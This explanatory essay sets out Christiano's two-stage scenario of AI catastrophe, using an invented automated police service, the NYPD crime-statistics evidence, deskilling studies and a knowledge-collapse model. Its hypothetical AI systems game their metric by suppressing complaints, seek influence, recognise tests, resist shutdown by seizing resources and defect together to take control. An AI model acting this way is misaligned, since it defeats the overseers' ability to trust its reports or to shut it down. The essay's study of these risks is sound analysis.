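# Influence-seeking AI in a society that already depends on automated systems

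## What is the two-stage scenario?

The two-stage scenario describes how artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe in a society that already relies on it. In the slow stage, people hand more and more decisions to automated systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and they gradually lose the ability to steer those systems or do without them. In the sudden stage, AI systems that have been seeking influence for their own ends stop cooperating. People then lose control quickly because too much depends on machines they can no longer replace.

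The main source for the scenario is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a short essay he posted on 17 March 2019 to LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites that host discussion of AI risk. Christiano researches AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He said that none of the concerns in the essay was new. The essay describes the problems he thinks matter most if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", which roughly means building systems that try to do what their operators want. A reader who expects researchers to solve it can accept most of the essay and remain an optimist. The essay gives no probabilities, and Ben Pace (2020), in *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion*, calls it solely an attempt to describe failure.

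### Christiano's two parts

Part I starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But if someone tries to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, no quick measurement shows whether the help was any good. Christiano lists similar pairs: reported crimes and actual crime, reported life satisfaction and a good life, wealth on paper and real control over resources. Easy-to-measure goals already have the advantage in human institutions. Machine learning, in which developers adjust a program until it scores well on some measure, increases that advantage because it can search a huge number of strategies for the one that scores best.

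People will try to harness this power by choosing measures that track what they care about, but Christiano expects the measures to stop tracking it. Companies come to profit mostly through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft, and lawmakers look for whatever appears to solve problems. For a while people notice and respond with better measures and bans on the worst tricks. But as the system grows more complex, fixing it becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people leave that to trial and error too, and the new process again pursues something measurable. Eventually, millions of optimizing systems together resist large attempts at reform.

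There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while. Many have a vague sense that something is off, but well-informed people disagree in good faith about whether it is, because the early symptoms look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Pace adds that figures for GDP, crime and life satisfaction all keep improving while people lose any independent way to check them. Christiano calls this ending "going out with a whimper".

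Part II adds patterns that tend to expand their own influence. Christiano's examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern exists inside a large system, it tends to spread unless competitors or deliberate suppression hold it back. He worries that training could produce AI systems like this, because scoring well in training is a good way to obtain influence. He wrote that he did not know how often this would happen.

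Early on, influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one would fail badly; for example, an automated corporation might take the money and run. Later, society would reach a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together, and after that these systems would have less reason to keep behaving as intended. Christiano guesses that this joint failure would begin during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In the cascade he calls "going out with a bang", a local shock makes a few systems malfunction, their failure enlarges the shock, more systems face conditions unlike those of their training, and frightened people add failures of their own. He also allows for a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order that has no effect, then discover that their emergency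 response depends on the same automated systems.

The essay connects its two parts in only a couple of places. Near the start, Christiano remarks that in practice the problems will interact with each other and with the instability caused by rapid progress. In Part II he writes that entrenched influence-seeking can produce a "rapid phase transition" from the world of Part I to a much worse one in which humans lose control entirely. He doesn't quite claim in either place that the slow stage causes the sudden one. The essay can be read as describing two separate dangers in the same world, and Pace's summary does present them as two failure modes. The stronger claim that the slow stage creates the conditions for the sudden one needs its own argument.

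The division into stages is not sharp, because Christiano sees no clear line between a system whose measure of success has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the measure at all. The scenario also assumes that AI is deployed fairly broadly. If capabilities jump fast enough, he expects something closer to the more familiar story of a sudden takeover, with the same basic problems occurring inside one AI lab instead of across the world.

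### An automated police service

Christiano uses law enforcement as an example in both parts of the essay, so it is a convenient case for defining some terms. The details below are invented and, as he warns, any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true as described.

A city wants its residents to be safe, and it automates its police service. Because safety is hard to measure, the city judges the service by how many complaints it receives. The complaint count is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Letting the automated system make decisions about patrols, arrests and investigations is *delegation*.

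At first complaints fall because the service improves and patrols arrive sooner. Later they fall because filing a complaint has become tedious, news of botched arrests no longer gets out, and residents who complained once have learned not to do so again. The system is now *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. It need not seek power for this to happen, and the city has not necessarily lost control of it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes misalignment from loss of control. A system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives stays controllable, but sufficient safety measures might also control one that does not.

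Meanwhile the city lets its detectives retire, closes the police academy and sells the old dispatch equipment. This shrinks its *recovery capacity*, the skills, staff, equipment and coordination with which people could restore essential functions and control after automated systems fail. At some point the city passes from use to *dependence*, meaning that it cannot withdraw the system without severe harm. A city whose officers use route-planning software but know the streets is only a user. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described an extreme form of dependence, with something like 100 billion AI workers doing the world's business. He said that by then people could not roll the change back, partly because almost all the "people" doing anything would not want them to.

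All of this belongs to the *slow stage*, when decisions pass to proxy-optimizing systems and people lose the ability to steer or replace them. The scenario could end there, in *gradual disempowerment*, if people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without coordinated power-seeking by the AI systems. *Lock-in* is a state of affairs that nobody can reverse in practice, whatever its cause.

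Now suppose that the police system was an *influence-seeking system* from the beginning, meaning one that acts to gain or keep influence over what happens, beyond what its task and its principals (the people it acts for) call for. It kept complaints low because that brought it a bigger budget, contracts with neighbouring cities and access to the courts' records. "Seeking" here describes the system's conduct and doesn't imply that it is conscious. The two versions of the system look identical from the mayor's office, since both deliver the number that the city asked for. The city can run tests, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how the system behaves on the street if it shows *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it recognizes or suspects a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by a large group of experts that grew out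 of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, found that real models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

An auditor eventually discovers the suppressed complaints, and the city moves to shut the system down. The system seizes resources and tries to defend itself, which is Christiano's example of a catastrophic but local failure. If human officers can still take over, the city has had a *warning shot*, a failure serious enough to alert people but small enough to recover from. Christiano adds that a society good at catching small failures early may never see a medium-sized one, and so may never get the scare that would justify expensive precautions.

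In the bad ending, the discovery comes too late. Similar systems run policing, payments and electricity across the country, and a cyberattack disrupts some of them. Many fail or defect together, either from a shared cause or in reaction to one another, which is called a *correlated automation failure*. Nobody has the staff or equipment to take over. This is the *sudden stage*, in which influence-seeking systems stop cooperating and people quickly lose control. The *transition* is the passage from the slow stage to the sudden stage, not the original handover of police work to a machine.

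### Three simpler pictures

In the two-stage scenario, many AI systems already hold the jobs that matter. The essay begins by setting aside what Christiano calls the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, associates sudden takeover with writers including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Such a takeover depends mainly on surprise and a gap in capability, so society's prior reliance on AI matters little. It could happen even if the police service were still entirely human that morning.

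In a different scenario, no AI seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental progress could end in existential catastrophe by slowly eroding human influence over economies, cultures and states. Existing trends and incentives would be enough, without a single transformative advance or an overtly hostile machine. This is roughly Part I without Part II. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes another gradual account, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which AI wears down economic and political systems until they are less resilient and more likely to fail. Even with a collapse, this would not be the two-stage scenario, because a weakened society can fail without any AI seeking power.

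People can also use AI to seek power for themselves. For example, a mayor might order the automated police to arrest political rivals, and the system would be doing exactly as it was told. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related case, in which someone designs or instructs an AI system to undermine human control. That person might be malicious or believe that less human control over AI would be better, and some people may want to remove restrictions because they have grown attached to their AI systems. Bengio and colleagues regard it as very uncertain how common such motives are and whether people who hold them could direct future systems this way. These cases differ from Christiano's scenario in whose aims drive events, but they can overlap with it, since he expects many humans to sympathize with the AI systems if there is a conflict.

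### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In passive loss of control, the broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people over-rely on it for decisions or other important social functions. In active loss of control, AI systems themselves act to undermine human control, for example by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gave a fuller account of passive loss of control, in which systems make decisions too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or people trust the systems so strongly that they stop checking.

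*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, which would make the passive kind a real loss too. It gives more weight to what people can no longer do than to what the machines can do. A police chief who cannot find out why arrests doubled last month has lost some control, even if the software is not seeking any.

The slow stage corresponds mostly to passive loss of control and the sudden stage to active loss of control. The fit is imperfect because a service that suppresses complaints to improve its score is already obstructing oversight, whether or not it seeks influence. Studies also tend not to cover the whole of a scenario that moves from one kind to the other. The 2026 edition limits its section on loss of control to the active kind and covers some of the passive kind under human autonomy, while Uuk and colleagues leave passive pathways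 out of their review of the evidence.

One part of the framework, the deployment environment, does join the two kinds. Bengio and colleagues hold that active loss of control requires systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the systems the opportunity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from a panel that the UN General Assembly established, gives nearly the same list: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the 2026 edition, how dangerous an environment is depends on how critical the surrounding processes are, what resources the system can reach and what it has permission to do. An automated police service handles emergency calls, controls cameras and vehicles, and has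 the power of arrest. Delegation gives AI systems all of this before any of them has misbehaved.

### The four links

For the slow stage to end in the sudden stage, four things have to hold together:

1. **Dependence.** People rely on automated systems for essential functions and cannot withdraw them without severe harm.
2. **Influence-seeking systems.** Some of those systems act to gain or keep influence beyond what their tasks and principals call for, and they have survived training, testing and oversight.
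3. **A reason to act.** At some point these systems stand to gain more by ceasing to cooperate than by carrying on.
4. **A failure beyond recovery.** The resulting breakdown spreads further than the remaining recovery capacity can repair.

If any link is missing, the outcome changes, though it may still be bad. Without dependence, the city dismisses its rogue police system and rehires officers. Without influence-seeking systems, the result is gradual disempowerment or a very large accident. If the systems never have a reason to act, they may go on serving people indefinitely, whatever their aims. If people can still repair the failure, it is a warning shot, though perhaps a terrible one. Christiano concedes that while a disaster is under way, it may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary breakdown of a complex society or from a war. The difference he cares about is that afterwards, powerful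 influence-seeking systems remain and people probably cannot get rid of them.

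## How could a society lose the ability to withdraw from automated systems?

The slow stage begins with a proxy that works. No city would let an automated system run its patrols based on a complaint count that had never been informative. Problems start later, when whoever is responsible for the count has run out of honest ways to improve it but still has to improve it.

### When the number stops tracking the goal

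New York's police department went through something like this without any AI. In 1994 it introduced CompStat, a management system that combined computer maps of crime with regular meetings where commanders answered for their precincts' figures. Most of the attention went to "index crime", a list of serious offences, and the department has publicized a fall in index crime of almost 80% since 1990. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020), an essay on the first half of Christiano's scenario, compares a reported fall of 80% with the fall of about 40% that officers described in interviews.

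Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so the 40% deserves little weight as a measurement, but it helps illustrate the mechanism. Reported crime depends on how many crimes happen and what share of them the police record. If crime fell by 40% while reports fell by 80%, the share recorded fell by two-thirds. A commander can lower reported crime by changing either factor. Preventing robberies is slow and gets harder once the easy gains are gone, whereas writing up a robbery as something else takes minutes. So the more headquarters presses commanders to lower the total, the more likely it is that the next drop comes from changes in recording rather than from less crime.

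In *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014) surveyed 1,770 retired New York officers and asked whether they personally knew of any instance in which someone had changed a crime report to make the numbers look better. Among those who retired between 1981 and 1993, before CompStat, 30.3% said yes. The share was slightly higher, 34.5%, among those who retired in CompStat's early years, from 1994 to 2001, and rose to 55.5% among those who retired between 2002 and 2012.

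The officers' accounts of pressure from their managers suggest why the jump came late. On a scale from 1 to 10, average pressure to reduce index crime rose from 4.46 before CompStat to 5.45 in the early years and 6.36 in the later ones. Pressure to report crime accurately rose from 5.25 to 5.75, then fell back to 5.28. The department initially strengthened both the incentive to lower the crime figures and the check on their accuracy, and the figures seem to have remained a fairly good proxy for crime. They became less reliable after the check weakened and the incentive kept growing.

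Respondents described larcenies that became "lost property" and a robbery that someone split into a larceny and an assault, both misdemeanours. Recordings by one officer, Adrian Schoolcraft, caught supervisors telling entire shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who wouldn't return to the station house. Hospital data, which precinct commanders don't control, point the same way. Emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, an increase of 90%, while the police reported a substantial decline. (Visits can also rise because more victims seek treatment or because hospitals change how they record it.)

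None of this measures how far the official crime rate departed from the true one. The survey counted officers who knew of altered reports, not the reports themselves, and some officers may have known only secondhand. The Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* notes that systematic manipulation seems at odds with Franklin Zimring's research on the city's long decline in crime. Both could be right, because crime can fall a great deal while the statistics exaggerate the fall. Clarke finds it plausible that pressure to hit the numbers made cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat, but the New York evidence doesn't show this.

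A committee led by former federal prosecutors called the department's audit programme "robust" but said that it could control better for error or manipulation, according to DNAinfo's *NYPD audit finds thousands of crimes were downgraded* (2013). The committee also found that the annual crime figures did not account for error rates among lesser offences, where a downgraded robbery would be recorded (Morganteen, 2013). It examined the auditing system, not the written complaints. The chair of the city's anti-corruption commission had earlier asked to see crime reports, but the department refused, the mayor rejected his appeal, and the chair resigned.

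Clarke expects AI systems that game their measures to be harder to catch than police commanders who do the same, because machine learning systems are more opaque than human institutions, whose behavior outsiders can usually explain at least roughly. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, disagreed in a reply to the essay, arguing that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains. He thought replacing individual people with machines needn't make an institution more opaque, though replacing a whole institution with one system probably would. Clarke accepted this but suspected that competition would push organizations made of AI systems towards unfamiliar designs that people find harder to understand.

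Some flawed proxies are still worth having. Clarke gives the example of academic publishing. Pressure to publish does some damage to research, but much important work still gets done, and nobody has an obviously better system. A society can live with many such proxies as long as it can correct the ones that go badly wrong.

### Five obstacles to correction

Clarke wrote the essay because Christiano hadn't really explained why people would fail to make such corrections in time. It offers five mechanisms.

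Short-term incentives can keep an automated system in use even after its faults are known. A police chief may realize that a predictive algorithm treats people of colour unfairly. But hiring staff to think through the problem costs money, reported crime may rise in the meantime, and the chief's career depends on reported crime. Firms and governments competing with rivals face a collective action problem. They might all be better off if everyone held back from automating, but any that held back alone would lose business, votes or influence. Shah questioned the policing example, arguing that it isn't clear people would, on reflection, prefer more crime, higher costs and only human bias to using the algorithm. Clarke conceded the point but added that even a defensible choice to use an algorithm can entrench it or set a precedent for worse ones.

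The next obstacle is regulatory capture. People who profit from a proxy-optimizing system will spend some of the profit to keep it in place. Clarke cites the $17 million that Facebook spent lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to respond to problems with user data and viral misinformation.

Uncertainty about whether the world is fine makes both of these worse. The systems improve the things that people measure, so anyone who thinks the world is fine can point to rising numbers, while anyone who disagrees has no such figures. The doubters might also be wrong, and the good-faith disagreement that Christiano expected is enough to prevent joint action.

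Dependency and deskilling make it hard to withdraw from automated systems, even for people who agree that they should. Clarke compares AI with electricity. If a study showed that electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would look for ways to modify the grid and for flaws in the study. They would be very unlikely to give up electricity, because doing so would destabilize society and expose it to other dangers. AI would also be hard to give up because most of the schools that train doctors, lawyers and managers will close if machines do most of the work in those jobs.

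Finally, the systems themselves may oppose attempts to take influence back, even if they have no desire for power. Switching off an automated police service will probably make residents report feeling less safe for a while, so preventing the shutdown would serve the objective of a system that optimizes for how safe residents say they feel. How much a system could do depends on how general it is. A narrow service that minimizes complaints until the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but a ten-year advertising campaign about the futility of complaining wouldn't help it meet that objective. A more general system could divide its opponents' attention, cut funding for research into better objectives, or undermine opposition leaders.

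Incentives, capture and ambiguity only delay correction, because competitors can sign a treaty, a captured regulator can lose its political backing, and evidence can resolve the ambiguity. Dependency is the hard case. The summary of Clarke's essay groups it with opposition as the mechanisms that could make lock-in permanent. Later in the essay, Clarke counts dependency among the sources of delay and cost, and asks whether people wouldn't eventually accept "costly reskilling and destabilisation".

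The later passage seems more accurate. People built medical schools once and could build them again if enough knowledge and time remain. Dependence also keeps AI in place, but not necessarily bad AI. A hospital that can't function without diagnostic software may still be able to retrain it or buy a better version. Dependence becomes permanent when people can neither do without the systems nor repair them, and the most direct way for repair to fail is for the systems to oppose it. Shah likewise gave dependency and opposition as his main reasons for expecting lock-in.

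### Three precedents

Clarke checks the mechanisms against three historical cases and calls the result far from decisive.

Climate change fits the mechanisms that cause delay. Electricity companies that burned fossil fuels did better in the short term than they would have by giving them up while competitors kept using them. According to Clarke, five oil companies have spent €251 million lobbying the EU since 2010, and scientists didn't reach a consensus on human-caused warming until the 1990s. The comparison is weaker for irreversibility, because climate damage becomes irreversible through physical changes that would persist even if every oil company vanished. The case therefore shows that people can recognize a problem and still act too late, but it offers little evidence about whether they could remove a technology they had come to regret.

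The agricultural revolution is a better analogy for dependency. Clarke draws on the argument that farming made the average life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard physical labour and a poorer diet (though the evidence on diet is disputed). But farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours, so it was dangerous not to farm. After some generations people could not go back, because hunting and gathering couldn't feed so many of them and they had probably lost many of the skills. This happened without anyone conspiring to bring it about. Unlike an influence-seeking AI, however, wheat could not plan, and the farmers kept making the decisions. The outcome is also hard to call a catastrophe over the very long run, so irreversibility alone does not determine how bad a change is. Clarke leaves that open for AI as well, with possibilities that range from slow extinction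 to a world better than today's.

The British colonization of New Zealand is the case closest to a loss of control. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future. Trade made the Māori better off at first. Each tribe had a strong reason to acquire British guns because tribes without them were devastated in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of New Zealand for roughly NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once the British were established, they began breaking agreements, confiscating land and waging war.

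Shah found this analogy surprisingly good, and it shows how a people can lose its influence through a series of individually reasonable bargains. But the British had their own aims from the start, and a homeland that could send more settlers. The two-stage scenario depends partly on AI systems having comparable aims, and the history of New Zealand can't establish whether they would.

Among Clarke's cases, dependency appears only in the history of farming and active opposition only in New Zealand. Clarke's most worrying version of the slow stage involves both a technology that people cannot live without and one that resists removal, but none of the cases combines them. Clarke also chose the cases because the mechanisms operated in them, and suggests looking for others in which they didn't.

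### Institutions that no longer need people

Farming and, later, factories made people lose many skills, but both still required human workers at most stages of production. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats this need for people as a major reason institutions have served human interests. States need taxes, workers and soldiers, and they rely on most citizens to obey the law without constant force. A state that needs an educated workforce and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people in its security services, and they can refuse an order or let the regime fall. Firms cater to consumers because consumers have money, mostly from wages. Harmful ideologies are also limited, because an ideology that destroys its followers runs out of people to spread it.

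If AI supplies the work, the tax revenue and the policing, a government depends less on its citizens. They may still vote, but the government loses less by ignoring them. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. These states tend to act more independently of their populations, and they can buy the loyalty of elites and the military.

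This evidence suggests a tendency but doesn't show how far it would go. Rentier states still need people to run them. Rights that states granted out of need may also outlast that need, because courts, habits and public expectations can help sustain them. It is also not obvious that institutions would drift very far if the AI systems inside them kept doing what people asked.

A healthy institution can sometimes hold a failing one in check, as when the state regulates markets or public opinion restrains the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions can also harm one another through the same kinds of influence. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence both government policy and cultural attitudes. Using one institution to repair another can also create a new weakness elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes the profits and pays everyone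 an income. This solves poverty, but the state no longer depends on the people for revenue, and they now depend on it for income. Citizens might then ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI-made media, which would give it more control over what they see and hear. Giving voters more power over the government would help limit that control, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to whatever is shaping voters' opinions.

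So each remedy may depend on an institution that AI is weakening at the same time. Some may still work. For example, redistribution could come with constitutional guarantees, or people could own shares in AI companies directly. But the argument undermines the assumption that the economy, state and culture offer three independent chances to notice and reverse a mistake.

The same paper describes a feedback loop in training and hiring. When people expect AI to take over a task, they stop learning it and employers stop teaching it, even if the machines aren't good enough yet. The shortage of skilled people then makes automation more necessary, so even a bad forecast about AI could help bring about the automation it predicted.

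### Good advice and lost knowledge

The MIT paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses an economic model to show how a society could lose knowledge even when everyone acts sensibly and the AI gives excellent advice.

In the model, a good decision requires two types of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms, applies to one case and is worthless without general knowledge. People learn both through the same effort, but each person's contribution to general knowledge is tiny and mostly benefits others, so nobody considers it when deciding how hard to study. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system, while posting the solution online mainly helps strangers.

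Now an AI system begins to offer accurate advice on each person's case. People study less, which is reasonable, and their decisions improve at first. But they also contribute less to the common stock of general knowledge, which needs constant renewal because the world keeps changing. The stock, $X$, changes from one period to the next as follows:

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda I e_t} + \Sigma^2$$

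Here $e_t$ is each person's effort, $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, $\lambda$ is how much a unit of effort adds to the stock of general knowledge, and $\Sigma^2$ is how fast the world changes, which erodes that stock.

The tipping point arises because the effort people put into learning also depends on the stock of knowledge. When people understand little about medicine in general, learning about one patient's symptoms does less good, so they put in less effort. If the stock is above a certain level, people learn enough to maintain it. Otherwise, declines in learning and knowledge reinforce each other until, in the basic model, both reach zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. If the AI is accurate enough, the high-knowledge state disappears, and the economy collapses from any starting point. According to the MIT Stone Center's plain-language summary, moderately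 accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI does more harm than good in the long run.

In the model, AI can destroy shared knowledge only if people respond very strongly to incentives. Effort $e$ reduces a person's utility by $e^{\alpha}/\alpha$, so a 1% drop in the reward for effort reduces effort by about $1/(\alpha-1)$ percent. The collapsed state is stable only if that figure is greater than 4. If it is 6, and the stock of knowledge halves when it is already scarce, the effort needed to maintain the remaining stock falls to about a quarter of its previous level, but the effort people choose falls to about an eighth. If people respond less strongly, perhaps because their profession has mandatory training, AI erodes shared knowledge without destroying it.

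The threshold of 4 doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is, or on whether there is any AI. So where collapse is possible, a community whose knowledge has fallen far enough will keep losing it even after switching the AI off. Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-step policy, which the Stone Center describes as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild the stock of knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. By the model's logic, the moratorium has to begin before knowledge has fallen that far. It would also require people to accept worse advice now for a common good later, which conflicts with the short-term incentives Clarke describes. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, calls the remedy politically infeasible.

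That critique also objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to incentives, and that people have long raised similar alarms about human thinking. Its strongest objection is that the basic model assumes AI produces no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's role in designing new proteins, so the assumption is false in the real world. They also consider an extension in which AI generates new knowledge. There, the same forces still operate as long as AI is not a perfect substitute for human effort, but the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that everyone in the model is identical and that generations don't overlap, and argues that including older people would change the results about stability.

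There is some evidence for the first half of the mechanism. Activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, declined as people turned to generative AI for the same help, and activity on Wikipedia followed a similar pattern on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Neither case shows a tipping point. The model is best read as showing how a society's capacity to recover could shrink even though each individual decision looks like an improvement. In the model, pooling human knowledge more widely always helps, and doing so seems sensible even if total collapse is unlikely.

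### The right to switch off and the ability to afford it

The city with the automated police service can cancel its contract on thirty days' notice, and it has a working shutoff switch in the control room. In that sense the city can still withdraw, and an auditor who checked only the contract and the switch would report that humans are in charge.

But the city will still need people to answer emergency calls on the thirty-first day. Recruiting and training enough officers would take perhaps three years, because the detectives have retired and the academy has closed. The courts accept evidence only in the system's format, and the city has long since moved the money for the old salaries to other things. A mayor who cancels will be in office for the bad years, and any improvement will come under a successor. Unless the system's harm is both large and visible, keeping it will look like the responsible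 choice every year. The harm is unlikely to be visible, since the city learns how policing is going mostly from the system's own figures.

A society has a nominal ability to withdraw from an automated system if it has the legal authority and technical means to switch the system off. It has a practical ability only if people can also live with the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that delegation alone does not disempower people, because they may still have effective decision rights, options for replacing the system and institutions capable of revising the arrangement. The city still has the formal right to decide, but it no longer has a replacement for the system.

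A city that relies on automated systems can lose the people who could replace them because of what other cities do. While neighbouring cities employ human officers, a city in trouble can borrow or hire some of them. If the neighbours automate too, the city's contract and off switch are unchanged, but the pool of officers is gone. No single city has much reason to pay to maintain that pool, just as no single programmer has much reason to maintain a public archive of bug fixes.

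Losing the ability to cancel matters even if the city never wants to cancel, because the risk of losing a customer pushes a supplier to keep its service acceptable. Once everyone knows that the city cannot realistically leave, the threat of cancellation stops working, and so do many other forms of control that depend on it. Inspectors can still write critical reports, for example, but the supplier can expect them to have no consequences.

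*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how a national government could lose this ability. Politicians formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. Elections and oversight boards continue, though a review of one AI system's decision may rely on another AI system. Parliament could still vote to stop using these systems, but it would then have to govern without anyone on its staff who understood the law.

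A city that notices its dependence in time can withdraw gradually. It could reopen its police academy and take back one district at a time while the system continues to police the rest. This would be expensive, but the city could afford it, unlike a sudden withdrawal. The plan depends, however, on the system doing its job properly for three years while the city prepares to replace it. A system that only seeks low complaint counts might do that, but its districts would look better on paper than those policed by inexperienced humans, and the mayor would have to explain why the city was paying more for worse numbers. An influence-seeking system would have a strong incentive to make the handover fail.

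## How dependent on AI are people and institutions now?

In late 2026, it is hard to find out how many people could stop using AI, although figures on how many use it are easy to find. About half of American workers reported using it in January 2026, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026). That figure includes both lawyers who occasionally ask a chatbot for a synonym and lawyers who can no longer draft a contract without it.

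People rely on a system, rather than just use it, when they have arranged their work or habits around it, so that losing it would slow them down or make their work worse. Dependence is stronger still, as with the city that can't get rid of its police software. Most research so far measures use or reliance, and the studies that come closest to measuring dependence are small or short.

### A week of conversations with Claude

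In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a local forest might ask an AI system to draft a public comment on a planned development, then send it even though it misstates their position.

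A transcript rarely shows what a person really values, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

Severe ratings were rare. The most common was for conversations that could badly distort a user's picture of reality, often because Claude agreed that the user was the victim of a conspiracy. It applied to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and later regretting it. These last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice don't necessarily come back and say so. At the 0.076%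 rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could badly distort a user's picture of reality.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with roughly 5% of those about healthcare and under 1% of those about software development. Software development accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

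Sharma and colleagues also rated reliance and dependency. At the mild level, users check with Claude habitually or feel uncomfortable without it. At the moderate level they have difficulty functioning without it, and at the severe level they can't get through the day. The researchers looked more closely at 3,850 conversations rated moderate or severe. In about a quarter of these, users' other sources of support were absent or estranged, or the users had rejected them. This part of the study comes closest to measuring dependence, but it relies on what people wrote about themselves and didn't test how they would manage without Claude.

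The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but they couldn't tell why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. Better models could also explain the rise, because when users have fewer plain failures to complain about, other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings.

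Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. This resembles the proxy problem in Christiano's Part I, since a company that trained its assistant to earn approval might unintentionally weaken its users' judgment. But the effect may be modest in practice. When Sharma and colleagues used one of the models Anthropic trains to predict human preferences to select among Claude's responses, the share of disempowering responses changed little.

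All these rates are rough. They cover one company's product and treat each conversation in isolation. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues describe how competition could turn individual cases into a society-wide loss of influence. They expect people to face competition from human-AI teams before they face it from autonomous AI systems. If members of these teams often let the AI's judgment replace their own, but the teams still outperform people working alone, more and more economically and culturally important work would express values that the people doing it don't hold. The effects on individuals could also compound, as people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations they would not have chosen.

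This mechanism is plausible, but the study's data give it little support. The highest rates were in people's private lives, while the mechanism requires distortion in economically or culturally important work. The study could still miss dependence in technical work, because the first model excluded purely technical conversations. Sharma and colleagues also don't count lost skills as disempowerment unless people need them to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their example is sailors who stop navigating by the stars once they have GPS. A company that could no longer maintain its own software without Claude would therefore barely affect these figures, though it would be a clear case of dependence.

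### Skill without the machine

Some of the most direct evidence on lost skills comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that began using AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021. Because of a research trial, doctors had the software on some days and not on others, so they kept doing some examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after, a drop of about a fifth. Each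 of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

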